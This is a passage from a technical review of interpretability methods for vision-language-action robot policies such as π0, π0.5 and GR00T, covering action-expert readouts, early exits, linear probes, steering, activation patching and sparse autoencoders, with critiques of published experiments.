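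Over ten rollouts, the "low" vectors gave the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors gave the shortest predicted steps, while random vectors changed little. The "high" and "fast" vectors also had little effect, and Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal motion as high and fast. In the speed test, the robot executed only the unmodified actions while the software recorded what each steered version would have done, so the test didn't show whether the arm could complete the task slowly.

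These experiments are easy to mistake for evidence about a flow-matching policy because Häon and colleagues often write "π0" where they used π0-FAST. In a figure caption, they describe steering π0 on the UR5, and the value vectors they list for "π0" include action tokens, which the original π0 doesn't have.

One can still multiply the original π0's value vectors by its unembedding. One can also steer with them, because a changed activation alters the keys and values of later layers, but the effect may be much weaker than in OpenVLA. When Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA with "up" vectors, those from the first half of the layers moved the gripper by 0.007 on average, those from the second half by 0.086, and those from all layers by 0.098. In π0, however, the late layers are the worst place to intervene. The feed-forward block in backbone layer 18 has no influence on the motion, and the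 one in layer 17 can affect it only through the expert's last layer.

### A second action output that the motors ignore

Some flow-matching policies do have action tokens in the backbone. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method from Physical Intelligence in which the backbone learns to predict FAST action tokens and perform ordinary vision-language tasks, while the action expert is trained with flow matching on the same demonstrations.

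The point of the method is to protect the backbone. A new action expert starts with random weights, and in π0 its early training signal flows back into the pretrained model and damages it. Driess and colleagues block that signal where the two parts meet. For the action tokens, attention computes

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

where $V_b$ and $V_a$ are the values of the backbone and action tokens, and $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the weights that the action tokens give them. The stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ leaves the numbers unchanged but lets no training signal through. The backbone's keys get the same treatment.

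Blocking the signal works only because the backbone has action tokens to learn from. With a frozen backbone, the policy failed completely at folding shirts. With the full method, it learned to clear a table about as fast as π0-FAST, whereas π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance.

At run time only the expert controls the robot. The continuous actions and the FAST tokens can't attend to each other, so the two outputs are parallel predictions from the same backbone. A logit lens at the last prompt token would read the distribution over the first FAST token. Reading a whole chunk would require the backbone to generate the remaining tokens one by one, which the deployed policy never does.

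This again gives the lens a proper target, the backbone's trained output distribution over actions. Experiments would have to show whether the expert samples from the same distribution.

### What agreement between the two outputs would require

Comparing the token head with the action expert requires many samples from each and a measure such as the energy distance. In the obstacle example, a good token head would give each side a probability of about 50%, and a good expert would go left for half the noise samples. A single token sequence and a single continuous chunk would then disagree half the time, even though the distributions match.

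A test that needs less compute is to tokenise the chunks that the expert produces and compute the probability that the backbone assigns to them. This takes one backbone pass per chunk. One baseline is the probability that the backbone assigns to chunks the expert produced for a different scene or instruction. Chunks produced for the current scene and instruction should score much higher.

Even then, agreement on familiar scenes would prove little, because both outputs are trained to imitate the same demonstrations, and two unrelated policies trained well on them would also agree. Tests with changed instructions and unfamiliar objects are more informative, because the two outputs could differ there.

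The strongest evidence would come from intervention. If changing a backbone state at layer 10 shifted both the token prediction and the expert's action chunk in the same direction, the lens would probably be picking up information that the expert uses. Sharing the backbone up to layer 17 doesn't guarantee that the two will shift together. The expert receives only the keys and values, so a direction that strongly affects the unembedding's output might barely reach the expert.

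Driess and colleagues evaluate the robot's behaviour, which the expert controls, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether the token head and the expert agree. For comparison, they also trained a version with both outputs but without the stop-gradient. It had trouble following instructions on a task that involved putting the right item in a drawer, although its backbone had learned action tokens too. A token head in the backbone therefore doesn't ensure that the expert follows language well. We would need that model's token predictions to know whether they followed the instruction when the expert didn't.

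They also replaced FAST with simple bins during training. The policy did worse than with FAST but better than with continuous actions alone, so the choice of tokens affects how well the expert performs, even though the robot never executes a token. Simple bins make the backbone easier to read, because each bin is a value of one coordinate and needs no decoding.

π0.5 is a less certain case. According to Driess and colleagues, it first trained on FAST tokens alone and received its expert afterwards. If someone then fine-tunes such a model on flow matching only, the action rows remain in the unembedding, but nothing keeps the backbone's states in line with them. A lens would go on producing action tokens, and one couldn't tell from the output that they had stopped meaning much.

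### Running the action expert on an unfinished backbone

The second approach needs no vocabulary. It comes from image generation, where a text encoder turns a prompt into states and a diffusion model turns those states into a picture. In *Diffusion Lens* (2024), Toker and colleagues take the text encoder's state after an earlier layer, apply the encoder's final normalisation and let the diffusion model draw an image from it:

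$$I_\ell = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The entire diffusion model replaces the unembedding. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) extends this idea to image encoders with the Diffusion Steering Lens, which is meant to show what an individual component adds to the residual stream rather than the whole stream at one depth.

The method carries over directly to GR00T, because its action module uses one set of backbone embeddings, which could be replaced with those of an earlier layer. It is harder to apply to π0 and π0.5, because their action experts take keys and values from every backbone layer, and stopping after layer $m$ leaves the later ones empty.

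Izzo and colleagues had to solve this problem for their early exits, and their solution also suits a lens. They project one state with each skipped layer's own matrices. If that state is simply $P_m$, the output of layer $m$, then for every later layer $i$

$$K_i = W_i^K\,\mathrm{norm}_i(P_m), \qquad V_i = W_i^V\,\mathrm{norm}_i(P_m)$$

with the usual rotation of the keys for position. These are exactly the keys and values that the backbone would have produced if layers $m+1$ onwards had added nothing. The logit lens makes the same assumption, so this is its natural counterpart, with the expert as the decoder.

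But this is more complicated than in a language model, because the expert also reads the backbone layers before the cut, which haven't changed. Expert layer $i$ reads the output of backbone layer $i-1$, so a cut after layer $m$ leaves the first $m+1$ expert layers with their normal input.

| π0.5 backbone stops after layer | Expert layers with normal input | Expert layers with substituted input |
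|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 9 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 13 | 5 |
| 14 | 15 | 3 |
| 16 | 17 | 1 |
| 17 | 18 | 0 |

A cut after layer 17 must reproduce the full policy's action exactly, and a cut after layer 16 will probably come close, whatever those states contain. The readings converge with depth partly because fewer layers remain after the cut to change the result.

This may explain one of Izzo and colleagues' results. As with the action expert, they compared plain truncation with trained exits. Trained exits worked better at every depth for SmolVLA, but only at the shallower cuts for π0.5, where plain truncation won at the deeper ones. Izzo and colleagues attribute this to π0.5's size, which they think makes its intermediate states informative enough without trained exits. But the π0.5 cuts also went deeper. If truncation filled the cache as above, π0.5's last two cuts changed the input to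 three expert layers and one expert layer, respectively, while SmolVLA's deepest cut on the same benchmark still changed the input to 7 of 32.

The trained exits have their own disadvantage at deep cuts because their output replaces the input to expert layer $m+1$ as well, which plain truncation leaves correct. Part of their training also pulls this output towards the state after the last backbone layer, which the expert never reads in the full model.

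One can find out how much the truncated state itself contributes by filling the later slots with keys and values from a different scene. If the expert still produces the right action, the layers before the cut supplied enough information for it.

### Why task success is a poor measure of a reading

Izzo and colleagues judged their exits by success rates. They combined backbone exits, expert exits and fewer denoising steps, and picked the best trade-off for each of two models on two benchmarks. On average, latency fell by 79.2% and computation by 31.8%, while success rose by 5.6 percentage points. On the Meta-World benchmark, π0.5's success rate rose from 64.9% to 72.2% with 14 backbone layers, 16 expert layers and two denoising steps.

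A shortened policy that does better than the full one is useful for running a robot, but it must be producing different actions, so it describes the full policy wrongly on the episodes where it improves. We should instead compare each lens reading with the full policy's finished action chunk for the same observation and noise.

Success rates are more useful for comparing tasks. With SmolVLA's backbone cut after layer 4 of 16, the robot still used a hammer successfully in every trial, but its success rate fell from 100% to 0% at opening a tap and from 100% to 33% at pressing a coffee machine's button. Izzo and colleagues think small targets need more visual processing. The tap result suggests that layer 4 either lacks something the action depends on or contains it in a form that neither the trained exit nor the frozen expert can use.

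### A policy that can act from every layer

An action expert trained only on states from the full backbone may respond badly to truncated ones, so a poor action doesn't show that the state is poor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A1*, remove this problem by training the policy at different depths. Their policy has a 28-layer language model and a flow-matching expert of about 400 million parameters. During training, they pick a random depth $i$, run the first $i$ layers of both parts, and train on the resulting action.

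At run time, A1 computes an action at successive depths and stops once two consecutive actions are close enough. In one example episode, it stopped at layer 3 or 5 for simple movements but continued to layer 17 or 25 to pick up a pot or turn on a stove. Two features of the design make it hard to infer from these stopping points where in the network each action takes shape.

The expert grows with the backbone, from three layers for a reading at layer 3 to 25 for one at layer 25, so a better action at layer 25 may come from the better decoder. Izzo and colleagues avoid this by setting the two depths separately. The stopping layer also depends on a chosen budget. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds so that a given share of training samples stops at each depth, and a tighter budget moves every stop earlier. The stopping layers can be used to rank situations by difficulty, but not to determine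 in absolute terms when an action is finished.

A1 also has a version without noise, in which a small network shared by all depths maps the states of dedicated action tokens directly to actions. This is nearly a built-in logit lens for actions, and it works at surprisingly shallow depths. On LIBERO, cutting computation by 76.6% lowered average success only from 96.5% to 92.3%.

However, random-depth training changes the model being read. It trains every layer to have an action ready, which ordinary training doesn't do, so the early layers of A1 may hold actions that are much closer to finished than those in the early layers of π0. With the flow-matching expert, random-depth training also raised success at full depth from 92.6% to 96.0%.

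### Fresh noise and warm starts

Running a flow-matching expert at every depth is slow. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds for a normal call and 4.44 seconds for ten denoising steps at every second layer. They therefore cut the steps to two and added a warm start, in which the action from one depth replaces the noise at the next.

| A1 with flow matching, LIBERO | Success | TFLOPs per episode | Seconds per episode |
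|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth, ten steps | 96.0% | 229.8 | 37.8 |
| Early exit, ten steps, from noise | 96.4% | 150.6 | 40.9 |
| Early exit, two steps, from noise | 95.4% | 167.9 | 27.5 |
| Early exit, two steps, warm start | 96.4% | 156.8 | 10.5 |

Zhang and colleagues say the warm start leads to earlier exits. This seems unlikely to account for the whole speed-up, because the time fell by 62% and the computation by only 7%.

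This works well for control, but noise and warm starts can both distort readings. Suppose every depth of the network has the same information about the obstacle, so a fair reading would be the same at each one. With two Euler steps, a starting value of $x$ leads to the action $\tanh x$. The table shows four successive depths under three procedures.

| Depth | New noise each time | Warm start from +0.5 | Same noise each time |
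|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 (from +0.5) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | −0.66 (from −0.8) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.83 (from +1.2) | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −0.20 (from −0.2) | 0.39 | 0.46 |

With new noise, the side on which the robot passes the obstacle seems to depend on depth. With a warm start, the readings drift slowly towards 0, which leads straight into the obstacle, while the correct actions are −1 and +1. Because these readings change by less and less, they look as if they are converging and would pass a test that compares neighbouring depths. Only the column with the same noise correctly shows that nothing changes, although its value of 0.46 is also a poor action because two steps are too few here.

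None of this matters when there is a single good action. Two ideal steps then lead to it from any starting point, so new noise and warm starts give the same action. LIBERO is probably closer to this case, which would explain why A1 loses so little. But one can't assume this for a new policy. To read one, it is safer to use the same few dozen noise samples at every depth, with the full number of steps and no warm start. This is too slow for a robot in motion but manageable for recorded data.

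### How much the action expert supplies by itself

An unembedding adds very little of its own to a reading, but an action expert has hundreds of millions of parameters trained on thousands of demonstrations. If it has learned what robots usually do in a kitchen, it might produce a sensible motion from a backbone state that contains almost no information.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Action Expert*, tested how much a denoising network has to learn about its tasks. They trained the U-Net of a Diffusion Policy to denoise gripper paths given only the matching joint angles, without images or instructions. Then they froze the U-Net and trained new image encoders and a new conditioning network on the tasks. The conditioning network scales and shifts the U-Net's channels, a method called FiLM.

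The frozen network did almost as well as one trained normally, with 62.2% against 63.6% on the MimicGen benchmark and 76.8% against 79.3% on LIBERO. It did equally well on MimicGen when its first training stage had no conditioning, but a frozen network with random weights scored 0%. So the first training stage had taught the network something necessary, apparently the general shape of robot motion.

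Zhou and colleagues conclude that the action expert holds little task knowledge. Their experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that it can work without any, since a normally trained expert may still memorise tasks. Their frozen network would be a useful decoder for reading the backbone because it has never seen a task, so any task-specific part of its output must come from the conditioning. They also found that a 5-million-parameter MLP could replace the 244-million-parameter U-Net and do slightly better on average on both benchmarks.

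The same result is a reason to distrust plausible readings. A network that has learned only to produce smooth motion will do so even from a meaningless state. A truncated policy's natural-looking reach towards the table is therefore not evidence that the backbone has located anything on it.

The result's implications for π0 are less clear. In a transformer version whose action tokens receive the observation through cross-attention, freezing the network lowered success on LIBERO from 76.4% to 5.9%. To check that attention was responsible, Zhou and colleagues tried several kinds of conditioning on a single transformer.

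| Conditioning, MimicGen | Normal training | Frozen network |
|---|---|---|
| AdaLN-Zero (scales, shifts and gates) | 64.0% | 64.5% |
| Adaptive RMSNorm | 63.8% | 60.0% |
| FiLM | 59.5% | 51.8% |
| Cross-attention | 61.3% | 19.8% |
| Observation as extra tokens | 56.3% | 19.5% |

These figures come from one random seed, but the gap is large. With attention, the frozen network includes the projections that turn the observation into keys and values, and these had never been trained on images. A decoder of this kind depends on the form of its input, so it is poorly suited to reading truncated states.

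Zhou and colleagues count π0.5 among the policies that use adaptive normalisation, but its normalisation carries only the flow time, and the scene still reaches the expert through attention. However, the projections for image and text tokens in π0 and π0.5 belong to the backbone, so they could still adapt if the expert were frozen. These policies therefore fall between the cases in the table. Zhou and colleagues tested only Diffusion Policy, in simulation.

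One can measure the expert's own contribution by giving it keys and values from an unrelated scene at every layer and recording the action. In π0, the robot's state should stay the same, because it reaches the expert through a separate token and can suggest a motion without the backbone. If a reading at layer 6 is no closer to the full policy's action than the unrelated-scene action is, the expert has probably filled in the motion by itself.

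## Methods that need no output map: probes, patching and sparse features

The velocity head and the action expert are each suited to a particular kind of input, so a reading from an earlier layer can be wrong just because the decoder doesn't suit that layer's state. Other methods bypass the policy's own decoder and, instead of reading a whole action, test something narrower, such as whether a state contains the height of the robot's hand, or what changes when a state from one run replaces a state in another.

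### Probes for positions and motions

A probe replaces the unembedding with a map that researchers train themselves, to predict a quantity they have chosen. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use a linear one:

$$\hat\xi = w_\ell\cdot x_\ell + b_\ell$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the average of all token states after backbone layer $\ell$, and $\hat\xi$ is the predicted quantity. They fitted a separate probe for every layer and quantity in OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, and tested each probe on a held-out 10% of the data. They left out the action expert in π0 and π0.5, so the probed states depend on neither the noise nor the denoising step.

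Probes on the best layer predicted the position of the robot's hand with an $R^2$ (the share of the variance explained) of 0.81 to 1.00, depending on the model and dataset, and the hand's orientation with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.99. Actions were harder to predict throughout. Their scores were also about a third lower on DROID, a dataset from real robots, than on LIBERO's simulated demonstrations, while the scores for position and orientation hardly changed.

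π0.5 had the highest average score for continuous quantities on both datasets. One possible reason is that π0.5's prompt can include the robot's state, so the probe only has to recover something already in the input, whereas π0's backbone has to work the state out from the images.

A low score for actions is harder to interpret than a high score for positions. The labels are the demonstrators' actions, averaged over a chunk. In the obstacle example, the best prediction is always 0, so $R^2$ is 0 even if the backbone contains all the information about the scene. A chunk that lifts an object by 5 cm and lowers it again averages to no vertical movement. To study the policy rather than the demonstrators, it would be better to run the expert on many noise samples and train the probe on the average of the finished chunks, one time step at a time.

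### Steering with a probe

A probe can be accurate even if the policy never uses the quantity it predicts. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore also change the states along the probe's direction. Their controller adds the smallest vector that brings the probe's prediction into a target range. If the prediction is above the upper limit $\xi_{\max}$, that vector is

$$u = (\xi_{\max}-\hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

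Suppose $w$ is (3, 4), $b$ is 0 and the average state is (2, 1). The prediction is 10. If the limit is 5, the controller adds (−0.6, −0.8) to every token, which changes the average to (1.4, 0.2) and the prediction to 5. The controller adds nothing if the prediction is within the range.

They tried this on π0.5 while it controlled a robot, both in simulation and on a real arm. The table shows how often the robot did what they wanted. "Value vectors" is the steering method of Häon and colleagues.

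| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Prompting | Value vectors | Probe-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle at the base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Put a banana, not a fork, in a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Put a glass bowl, not a plastic one, in an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

(In the last two tasks they scored only which object the robot picked up.)

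So a linear direction in the backbone can change what a flow-matching policy does, even though no linear map leads from the backbone to an action. However, the robot still used the wrong grasp in about a quarter of the trials, even though the controller is designed to always put the probe's prediction in the target range. The experiments also didn't test pushes of the same length in random directions as a control, and a push along some direction can move the robot even if the policy rarely uses that direction on its own.

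To keep the lift below 10 cm or above 20 cm, one comparison method drew up to 100 action chunks at every replanning step, each from fresh noise, and picked one that met the limit. This satisfied the constraint in fewer than 10% of rollouts. Fresh noise evidently seldom changed the height of the lift enough, whereas the change to the backbone often did.

### The instructed object is decodable, but the robot picks up another one

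Jiang and colleagues created cases where a probe's reading directly contradicted the robot's behaviour. Each of the ten scenes in LIBERO-Object has its own usual target object. They kept the scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction, always to another object within reach, then recorded which object the robot went for.

| Policy and setting | Instructed object | Original object |
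|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

They then averaged the states of the instruction tokens at each layer of π0.5 and GR00T and trained linear probes to predict the instructed object. The probes were almost always right, both before and after the policies were fine-tuned on these tasks. So the states contained the name of the new object even while the robot reached for the old one.

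This clearly shows that a fact can be decodable without controlling the action, but it is weaker evidence of what the policy understands. All 60 instructions follow one template and differ only in the object's name, so the average of the word embeddings would already tell them apart before the first layer. Each name also occurs in six scenes, so the probe has usually seen the same name during training. The result shows that the layers don't erase the name. Testing whether the policy links the name to an object in the image would take a harder probe, such as one that predicts the named object's position from the instruction tokens. If that worked too, the failure would have to come later, in how the policy uses the link.

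Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of this link in the attention. In one example, they changed the instruction from "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", and the attention from the new words stayed on the tomato sauce. They also estimated that, for π0.5, the instruction contributed 26–28% of the attention output reaching the action tokens on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. A small share can still have a large effect, since a few words can decide between two objects.

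Language matters when the scene doesn't determine the task. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran π0.5 with an empty prompt. Its success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 trials. A linear probe on the late layers could still classify the type of prompt with more than 99% accuracy across all the language-conditioned policies they studied.

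### Patching the action expert

Activation patching drops the readout altogether. It moves part of one run into another and measures whether the output changes. Wulff and Cangelosi did this in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to find the layers through which the instruction affects the motion. For each layer the procedure is:

1. Run the policy with the original instruction and store the output of every attention block in the expert.
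2. Run it again with an altered instruction.
3. Repeat the altered run, but at one layer substitute the stored output from the original run.
4. Compare the errors of the velocities from the last two runs.

The error is the squared distance between the predicted velocity and the flow-matching target, $a-\epsilon$, where $a$ is the demonstrated action and $\epsilon$ is the noise. This suits a denoising policy because it takes only one pass through the expert and doesn't require generating a full action chunk. The test used 10,000 moments from the LIBERO-10 demonstrations and five kinds of changes to the instruction: synonyms, broader terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions, objects absent from the scene, and removing the instruction.

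All three runs need the same noisy chunk and the same flow time. If the noise differed, the substituted output would carry over the original run's noise as well as its instruction, and the target $a-\epsilon$ would change too. Wulff and Cangelosi fixed the random seed but don't state whether the runs shared their noise and flow time.

In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in roughly the first ten layers and faded after the middle. They rose and fell with the cross-attention layers, through which the instruction enters. In π0.5, they were largest in the very first layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12. Reversed directions had the largest effects in the early layers of both models, while naming an absent object changed little. π0.5 responded more to changed verbs, and GR00T to changed nouns. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and each model's wiring as a hypothesis,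 since the models differ in many other ways.

The wiring also makes small effects hard to interpret. In π0.5, restoring the original output at layer 3 doesn't stop the altered instruction from re-entering from the backbone at layer 4, so a layer may matter a good deal yet show little effect when patched alone.

Squared error can also hide a change. If the target velocity is 2.0 and the altered run gives 1.5, the squared error is 0.25. Patching that moves the velocity to 1.8 lowers the error to 0.04, but patching that moves it to 2.5 leaves the error at 0.25, so the measured effect is zero even though the velocity changed by 1.0. The demonstrated action is also the wrong standard when the direction in the instruction is reversed, because a policy that correctly followed "right" would score worse than one whose action did not change. Measuring the change in velocity directly would avoid both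 problems.

Wulff and Cangelosi calculate each effect by subtracting the error of the altered run from that of the patched run. A negative effect therefore means that the original activation improved the velocity, as one would expect from a layer that uses the instruction. They nevertheless treat negative values in some late layers as surprising, and suggest that later components partly repair the damage. This explanation may be unnecessary, but the sign does not affect the layer patterns, which depend only on the size of the effects.

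They also compared the states themselves using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of states have the same pattern of similarities among their members. In GR00T, reversing a direction hardly changed this pattern, even though it had some of the largest effects on the velocity. Evidently, a small change in the states can greatly affect the velocity if it lies in a direction that later layers use.

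### When a gradient can stand in for patching

Patching needs one extra run for every layer, so Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a cheaper estimate called attribution patching. It takes the gradient of the error $M$ in the altered run and multiplies it by the difference between the two activations:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (h_{\text{orig}}-h_{\text{alt}})\cdot\nabla_{h_{\text{alt}}}M$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of the substitution at every layer. The estimate was checked by doing the real substitution at selected layers.

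| Agreement with real patching | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

The estimate is almost as good as measuring the real effect for GR00T, but it is nearly useless for π0.5, even for ranking the layers. The worst cases were reversed directions at layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, where the estimate was close to zero and the real effect was large and negative. Leaving out reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251.

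Like the Jacobian of the action, the gradient describes small changes around one state. Attribution patching assumes that this description still holds at the state from the original instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi think nonlinear effects build up over the following layers. Depth can't be the whole reason, because GR00T's action module has 32 layers and π0.5's expert has 18.

The error measure may also cause part of the failure. In the example above, the gradient of the error with respect to the velocity is −1 when the velocity is 1.5. If patching changes the velocity to 1.8, the estimated effect is −0.3 and the true effect is −0.21. If it changes the velocity to 2.5, the estimate is −1.0 and the true effect is 0. These estimates are wrong even if the velocity depends exactly linearly on the activation, because the squared error is curved. Testing whether π0.5 itself is too nonlinear would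 require comparing the predicted change in velocity with the actual change.

This matters for anyone who wants to bring the Jacobian lens to robot policies. Gurnee and colleagues introduced that lens for language models in July 2026. In an action expert, the analogous reading after layer $\ell$ of denoising step $i$ would be

$$\hat v_i^{\,\ell} = W\,\mathrm{AdaNorm}\big(\bar J_i^{\,\ell}\,h_i^{\,\ell},\,\tau_i\big) + c$$

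where $\bar J_i^{\,\ell}$ is the derivative of the expert's final state with respect to $h_i^{\,\ell}$, averaged over many observations and noise samples. No one seems to have published such a lens for an action expert. It would still give a velocity and not an action, and it would need a separate average for each denoising step. It would also have to deal with the exchange between action tokens, since a token's final state depends on the earlier states of all the others.

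GR00T looks like the easier place to start, because its gradients predicted the effect of replacing an activation in Wulff and Cangelosi's experiment. But they computed each gradient at the observation they were studying. A lens with one fixed matrix also requires the gradients to be similar across observations, which their experiment didn't test.

### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues extended patching from single moments to whole episodes. They recorded a policy's states during one task, then wrote them into the same policy while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. In π0.5, they replaced the states of all 50 action tokens at layers 16 and 17 of the expert. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot's actions resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the task it had been given.

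They conclude that the expert holds a "coordinate-bound motor program", a path tied to fixed positions in the workspace. However, they count layers from zero, so layer 17 is the last one. After it come only the final normalisation and the velocity head, and these depend on nothing but the state and the flow time. If the recorded states replace the new ones at all ten denoising steps, every velocity is a recorded velocity. With $a_A$ for the recorded action, and $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$ for the starting noise of the recorded and the new run, the robot's action is

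$$a = a_A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

With the same starting noise, this is an exact playback of the recorded action, whatever the expert has learned about tasks or coordinates.

Grant and colleagues used the same noise on a real UR10e arm. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm and injected the recorded states, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. Random vectors of the same length produced the recorded behaviour in 1 of 48 trials, but this rules out only the possibility that any disturbance would produce it. They did not test direct playback of the recorded motor commands, which would have had the same result as the injection. Injecting states at an early expert layer would be more informative, because most of the network could then still respond to the new scene.

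Their measure of success is also lenient. In a smaller test with 54 episodes per condition, they shuffled the order of the recorded steps, and 87.0% of episodes still counted as following the recorded task.

The comparison between models has a similar weakness. In SmolVLA, Grant and colleagues replaced only the output of each feed-forward block and let the rest of the residual stream pass through unchanged. Only 52.1% of episodes followed the recorded task. They attribute this to the way SmolVLA's expert alternates between reading the backbone and exchanging information among action tokens, but the weaker effect could come from the weaker intervention.

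Another of their experiments avoids the problem because it edits the backbone, far from the output. They replaced the instruction with function words of the same length, and π0.5 completed the intended LIBERO-Goal task in only 12 of 150 episodes. When they restored the states that the real instruction would have produced at those token positions, success rose to 137 of 150, close to the 139 with the real instruction. Adding a single direction to all the instruction tokens at layer 2 gave 113 successes, compared with 6 for a random direction of the same length and 2 for the edit for another task.

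The edit worked at layers 2 and 5, but a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed. This fits π0.5's architecture, because when the edit is made at layer 9, more than half of the expert's layers still read the meaningless words.

This is good evidence that the backbone passes the goal to the expert in a simple form. It doesn't contradict the target-replacement results, because nothing competed with the restored goal here. In LIBERO-Object the scene itself suggests a target, and Grant and colleagues didn't test whether their edit could override it.

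### Sparse autoencoders on action tokens

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each state as a sum of a few of them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(h-b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_e^\top z + b$$

TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the others to zero. For π0.5's expert, whose states have 1,024 numbers, the dictionary can have 8,192 features. These features replace the rows of the unembedding, but they have no names. Grant and colleagues assigned names by comparing how strongly each feature responds in tasks with and without a concept such as "open" or "bowl". They trained more than 520 autoencoders on five policies and ran over 420,000 robot episodes across all their experiments.

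The test of a dictionary was to replace a layer's states with the reconstruction $\hat h$ and let the robot act. It compared reconstructing each action token separately with reconstructing the average token once and copying the result to every position. The table shows success rates averaged over layers and tasks. OpenVLA-OFT does not use noise, and X-VLA is another flow-matching policy.

| Policy | Unmodified | Each token separately | Average token |
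|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA, expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging ruins π0.5 even though the reconstruction explains more than 95% of the variance. Grant and colleagues think the average loses the difference between phases of the movement, such as approaching and grasping. The denoising process suggests a simpler reason. If two actions in a chunk should both end at 0.6 but have noise values of −1.4 and 0.2, they need velocities of 2.0 and 0.4. If both tokens have the same final state, both get the same velocity, say 1.2, and the actions end at −0.2 and 1.4, still 1.6 apart like the noise.

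By this argument, averaging should also ruin X-VLA and GR00T, but the evidence on them is confusing. Grant and colleagues write in one place that these two models tolerate averaging only if the result is added to the original state as a correction, and in another that the figures above come from full replacement. SmolVLA is easier to explain because the reconstruction again replaces only the feed-forward output, so each token keeps the rest of its state.

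Averaging over tokens is less of a problem for reading activations than for writing to them. Buurmeijer and colleagues' probes average over all tokens and still recover the hand's position. Their controller adds the same vector to every token, which preserves the differences between tokens.

In π0.5's backbone, averaging at layers up to 12 made the robot fail, but at layers 14 to 17 it still succeeded in 60 to 85% of episodes. Grant and colleagues take this as a sign that the late states encode the goal and scene the same way at every position. But the late backbone states reach only the last few expert layers, and the output of layer 17 reaches none, so the policy would still work after almost any change there.

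### Features that identify a task without driving it

A feature can match a concept closely without affecting what the policy does. On LIBERO-10, a single π0.5 feature could perfectly separate the tasks that involve opening something from those that don't, but with only ten tasks and thousands of features, such a match is more likely to arise by chance. When Grant and colleagues switched off features chosen for matching a concept, the success rate on LIBERO-Object stayed at 93%. Switching off features that tracked the motor commands lowered it by 14 percentage points. Across the five policies, removing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tried.

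They also report that discrete action tokens prevent this kind of intervention. When they put reconstructed states into the original OpenVLA, its success rate was 0% at every layer except the last, although the reconstruction explained 87 to 96% of the variance. They attribute this to small errors that push the model into the wrong bin and then accumulate over the seven tokens of an action. This explanation is less certain than the failure itself, because a neighbouring bin is a nearly identical movement and because OpenVLA-OFT, their comparison model, differs in its training and decoding as well as its output. Häon and colleagues also steered OpenVLA through its feed-forward neurons, so discrete tokens don't rule out interventions in general.

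Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the expert produces the movement. For π0.5, they support this with a classifier that identifies the task from the states. They compare 76.4% accuracy in the backbone with 62.6% in the expert, but those figures come from the backbone's best layer and the expert's last. The gap is 10 points between the best layers (76.4% and 66.4%) and 6 points between the last layers (68.9% and 62.6%). Restoring the goal by editing the backbone is much stronger evidence that the backbone selects it.

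### Choosing a method

The table lists each method, including the action lens and the truncated backbone, with the question it can answer. For every method that changes or compares expert states, it helps to repeat the test with a few dozen noise samples.

| Question | Method | Hold fixed | Check that would expose a false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a backbone state contain a given quantity? | Linear probe | Layer and choice of tokens (noise and step have no influence) | Hold out whole scenes and tasks, and fit the same probe to the input embeddings |
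| Does an expert state contain it? | Linear probe for each step | Denoising step | Fit the same probe to the noisy chunk alone |
| Does changing the probed quantity change the action? | Steering along the probe's direction | Observation and starting noise | Use a random direction of the same length and compare finished chunks |
| Through which expert layers does the instruction act? | Activation patching | Observation, noisy chunk and flow time | Patch a run with its own activations, which must change nothing |
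| Which of many layers are worth patching? | Gradient estimate | Observation, noisy chunk and flow time | Do the real substitution at a sample of layers |
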